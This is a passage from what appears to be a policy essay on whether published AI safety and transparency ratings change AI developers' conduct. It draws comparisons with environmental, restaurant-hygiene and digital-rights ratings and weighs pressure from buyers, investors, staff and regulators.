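The scoring method makes this unsurprising. Pause pledges count mainly toward the safety-frameworks domain, one of six. Even if every expert had lowered Anthropic's grade in that domain by a whole letter, its overall score would have fallen by only 0.17 points, and it would still have ranked first. The experts criticized the retreat severely in their comments, but a company that cared only about its grade had almost nothing to lose by retreating. This is another reason to keep a separate record of pledges.

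#### What companies have said

No company appears to have said publicly that the AI Safety Index changed any of its decisions. Tegmark's account is useful, but he leads the organization that publishes the ratings, so he has an interest in their success.

The testimony about the Transparency Index is slightly better. Some developers told Bommasani and colleagues that they took part because customers had asked how transparent their products were. Others said they already gave customers more information than they could make public. According to Wan and colleagues, some companies also set up internal processes for compiling the reports. These statements are about responding to the index and disclosing information, and none describes a company delaying a release because of its score.

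### Stronger evidence from other industries

#### Polluters

Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel's *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (2010) examined environmental ratings by KLD, an agency that advised investors who wanted to avoid irresponsible companies. In the early 2000s KLD expanded its coverage from about 650 large American companies to about 3,000. It chose the new companies mainly by size, not because of a recent scandal or clean-up, so the expansion worked somewhat like an experiment.

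One study tracked several hundred companies' toxic emissions, which American factories have to report to the government. Companies whose first rating was poor later improved more than companies with a better rating or none. The response was strongest in heavily regulated industries and among companies with cheap ways to improve.

This is evidence that companies changed what they did, although they estimate many of their own emissions figures. KLD did not assign poor ratings at random, so poorly rated companies may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their later emissions. The finding about cheap improvements matters most because it suggests companies respond when a better rating is worth more to them than the change costs.

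#### Restaurants

In January 1998, Los Angeles County began issuing hygiene grade cards to restaurants, and many of its cities required restaurants to post them. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) compared restaurants before and after the change, and across cities that introduced the requirement at different times. Average inspection scores rose by about 5%. An A raised a restaurant's revenue by an estimated 5.7%, while a C lowered it by about 1%.

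Some of the rise in scores could have come from lenient inspectors, who knew that a point or two might decide a restaurant's grade. So Jin and Leslie also looked at hospital admissions for food-related illness. They estimated that the cards reduced these admissions by 20%, compared with the rest of California. The study became a standard example of how publishing grades can protect people.

Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader disputed the health finding in 2019, using more hospital data and new records of illnesses that doctors must report. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck southern California before Los Angeles introduced the cards, so illness was unusually high and would have fallen without the cards. When they applied the same method to other counties there, which had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent benefit.

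Their reanalysis undermines the claim that fewer people became ill, but mostly not the evidence on customers and inspection scores. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 could mislead researchers studying AI ratings in the same way. If companies tightened their security afterwards, researchers comparing before and after might credit the Index published that month. Ho now sits on the Transparency Index's advisory board, so its researchers can get advice from someone who knows this problem well.

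A rating can also change conduct for the worse, as the cardiac report cards did when surgeons turned away sicker patients.

#### Ranking Digital Rights

People other than customers can also act on a rating. Ranking Digital Rights scores technology companies on how their policies protect privacy and free expression. Lauren Kogen, a communication researcher, studied its 2018 index of 26 companies by reading internal documents and interviewing people involved, including representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups. She concluded that the index had clear influence and that indexes can be useful resources for social movements.

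Interviews can reveal how a rating reaches decision-makers, which a statistical study might miss. For example, campaigners can take a low score to a company or a legislator and ask for a specific change. But interviews cannot show how large the effect was, and both the companies and the campaigners may have had reasons to call the index important.

### Whether the same conditions hold for AI developers

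These studies suggest that ratings work best when buyers can easily switch to another company, when improvement is cheap, and when companies fear regulation. These conditions only partly hold for AI developers in 2026, and they hold much better for some standards than for others.

#### Buyers who can switch

A diner who sees a C grade in a restaurant's window can eat elsewhere. Business customers can often switch AI models fairly easily too, and the high scores of IBM and Writer in the Transparency Index suggest that openness helps sell models to businesses.

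There is less evidence that buyers use the safety grades. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) recommends the AI Safety Index for judging how suppliers govern themselves, and Exame advises companies to use the Transparency Index when writing questions for suppliers. This advice comes from journalists, and neither article documents a buyer who followed it. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for choosing language models in the German public sector, cites the Transparency Index but takes its own transparency criteria from the EU's code of practice.

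Buyers also have little reason to reward a company for pausing. A restaurant's customers benefit directly from a clean kitchen, whereas a pause benefits everyone, including rival labs' customers, and the buyer may have to wait longer for a better model. Some buyers punish restraint, as the Pentagon did when Anthropic refused its terms.

#### Investors and staff

KLD wrote its ratings for investors, but investors in AI seem to have paid little attention to safety or transparency scores. Wan and colleagues describe OpenAI as the world's most valuable private company in 2025, the year its transparency score fell by 14 points. Investors might care more about a rating that predicted lawsuits or fines, because those cost them money. After the July attacks, a rater could test whether the companies with the worst incident-reporting scores went on to face the most legal trouble, though there are too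 few companies for a firm answer.

Staff are a more promising audience. The labs compete fiercely for a small number of researchers, and many employees showed their concern by signing "Pacing the Frontier". Bommasani and colleagues expect an index to help employees already arguing for more openness inside their companies. But no public evidence shows that recruits have turned down a lab because of its grade. A rater could survey researchers who recently chose between job offers and ask whether they had seen the scores and if so, whether these affected their choice.

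#### Cheap improvements

In the evidence on AI ratings, companies have disclosed documents and rewritten policies but given up little that was valuable to them. This fits the difference in what each step requires, since publishing a whistleblowing policy takes some lawyers' time, while pausing development could lose a company its lead.

In 2025, Anthropic declined to give the Transparency Index information on 27 of its 100 indicators, saying it was proprietary. Google said that exact computing figures could help competitors work out its methods. Both companies were willing to describe their security measures, which were less commercially sensitive.

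In the invented payoffs at the start, an insincere company kept a pause only if the reward was above 1. The reward from existing ratings has been enough to get companies to publish a document, but that may take a reward far below 1. Ratings would be more likely to affect the less demanding coordination standards, such as telling rivals about incidents or giving outside testers 20 days instead of five.

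#### A threat of regulation

This condition holds much better now than when the first scorecards appeared, because of this year's new laws and investigations. If AI companies behave like the polluters KLD rated, they should now respond more to bad ratings, because officials can use a published weakness to decide what to investigate.

Ratings can also influence regulation. Wan and colleagues report that policymakers drew on the first Transparency Index for the EU AI Act's transparency requirements and for a bill in the US Congress. They are describing their own work's influence, and one of the index's leaders, Rishi Bommasani, also helped write the EU's code of practice. But their account fits Kogen's finding that an index can have an effect through people who use it to press for change.

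For a coordination standard, this route has an advantage over pressure on individual companies. A lab that gives outside testers more time because of a low score still risks falling behind a rival that does not. If legislators turn the same indicator into a legal duty, every lab they regulate must accept the delay.
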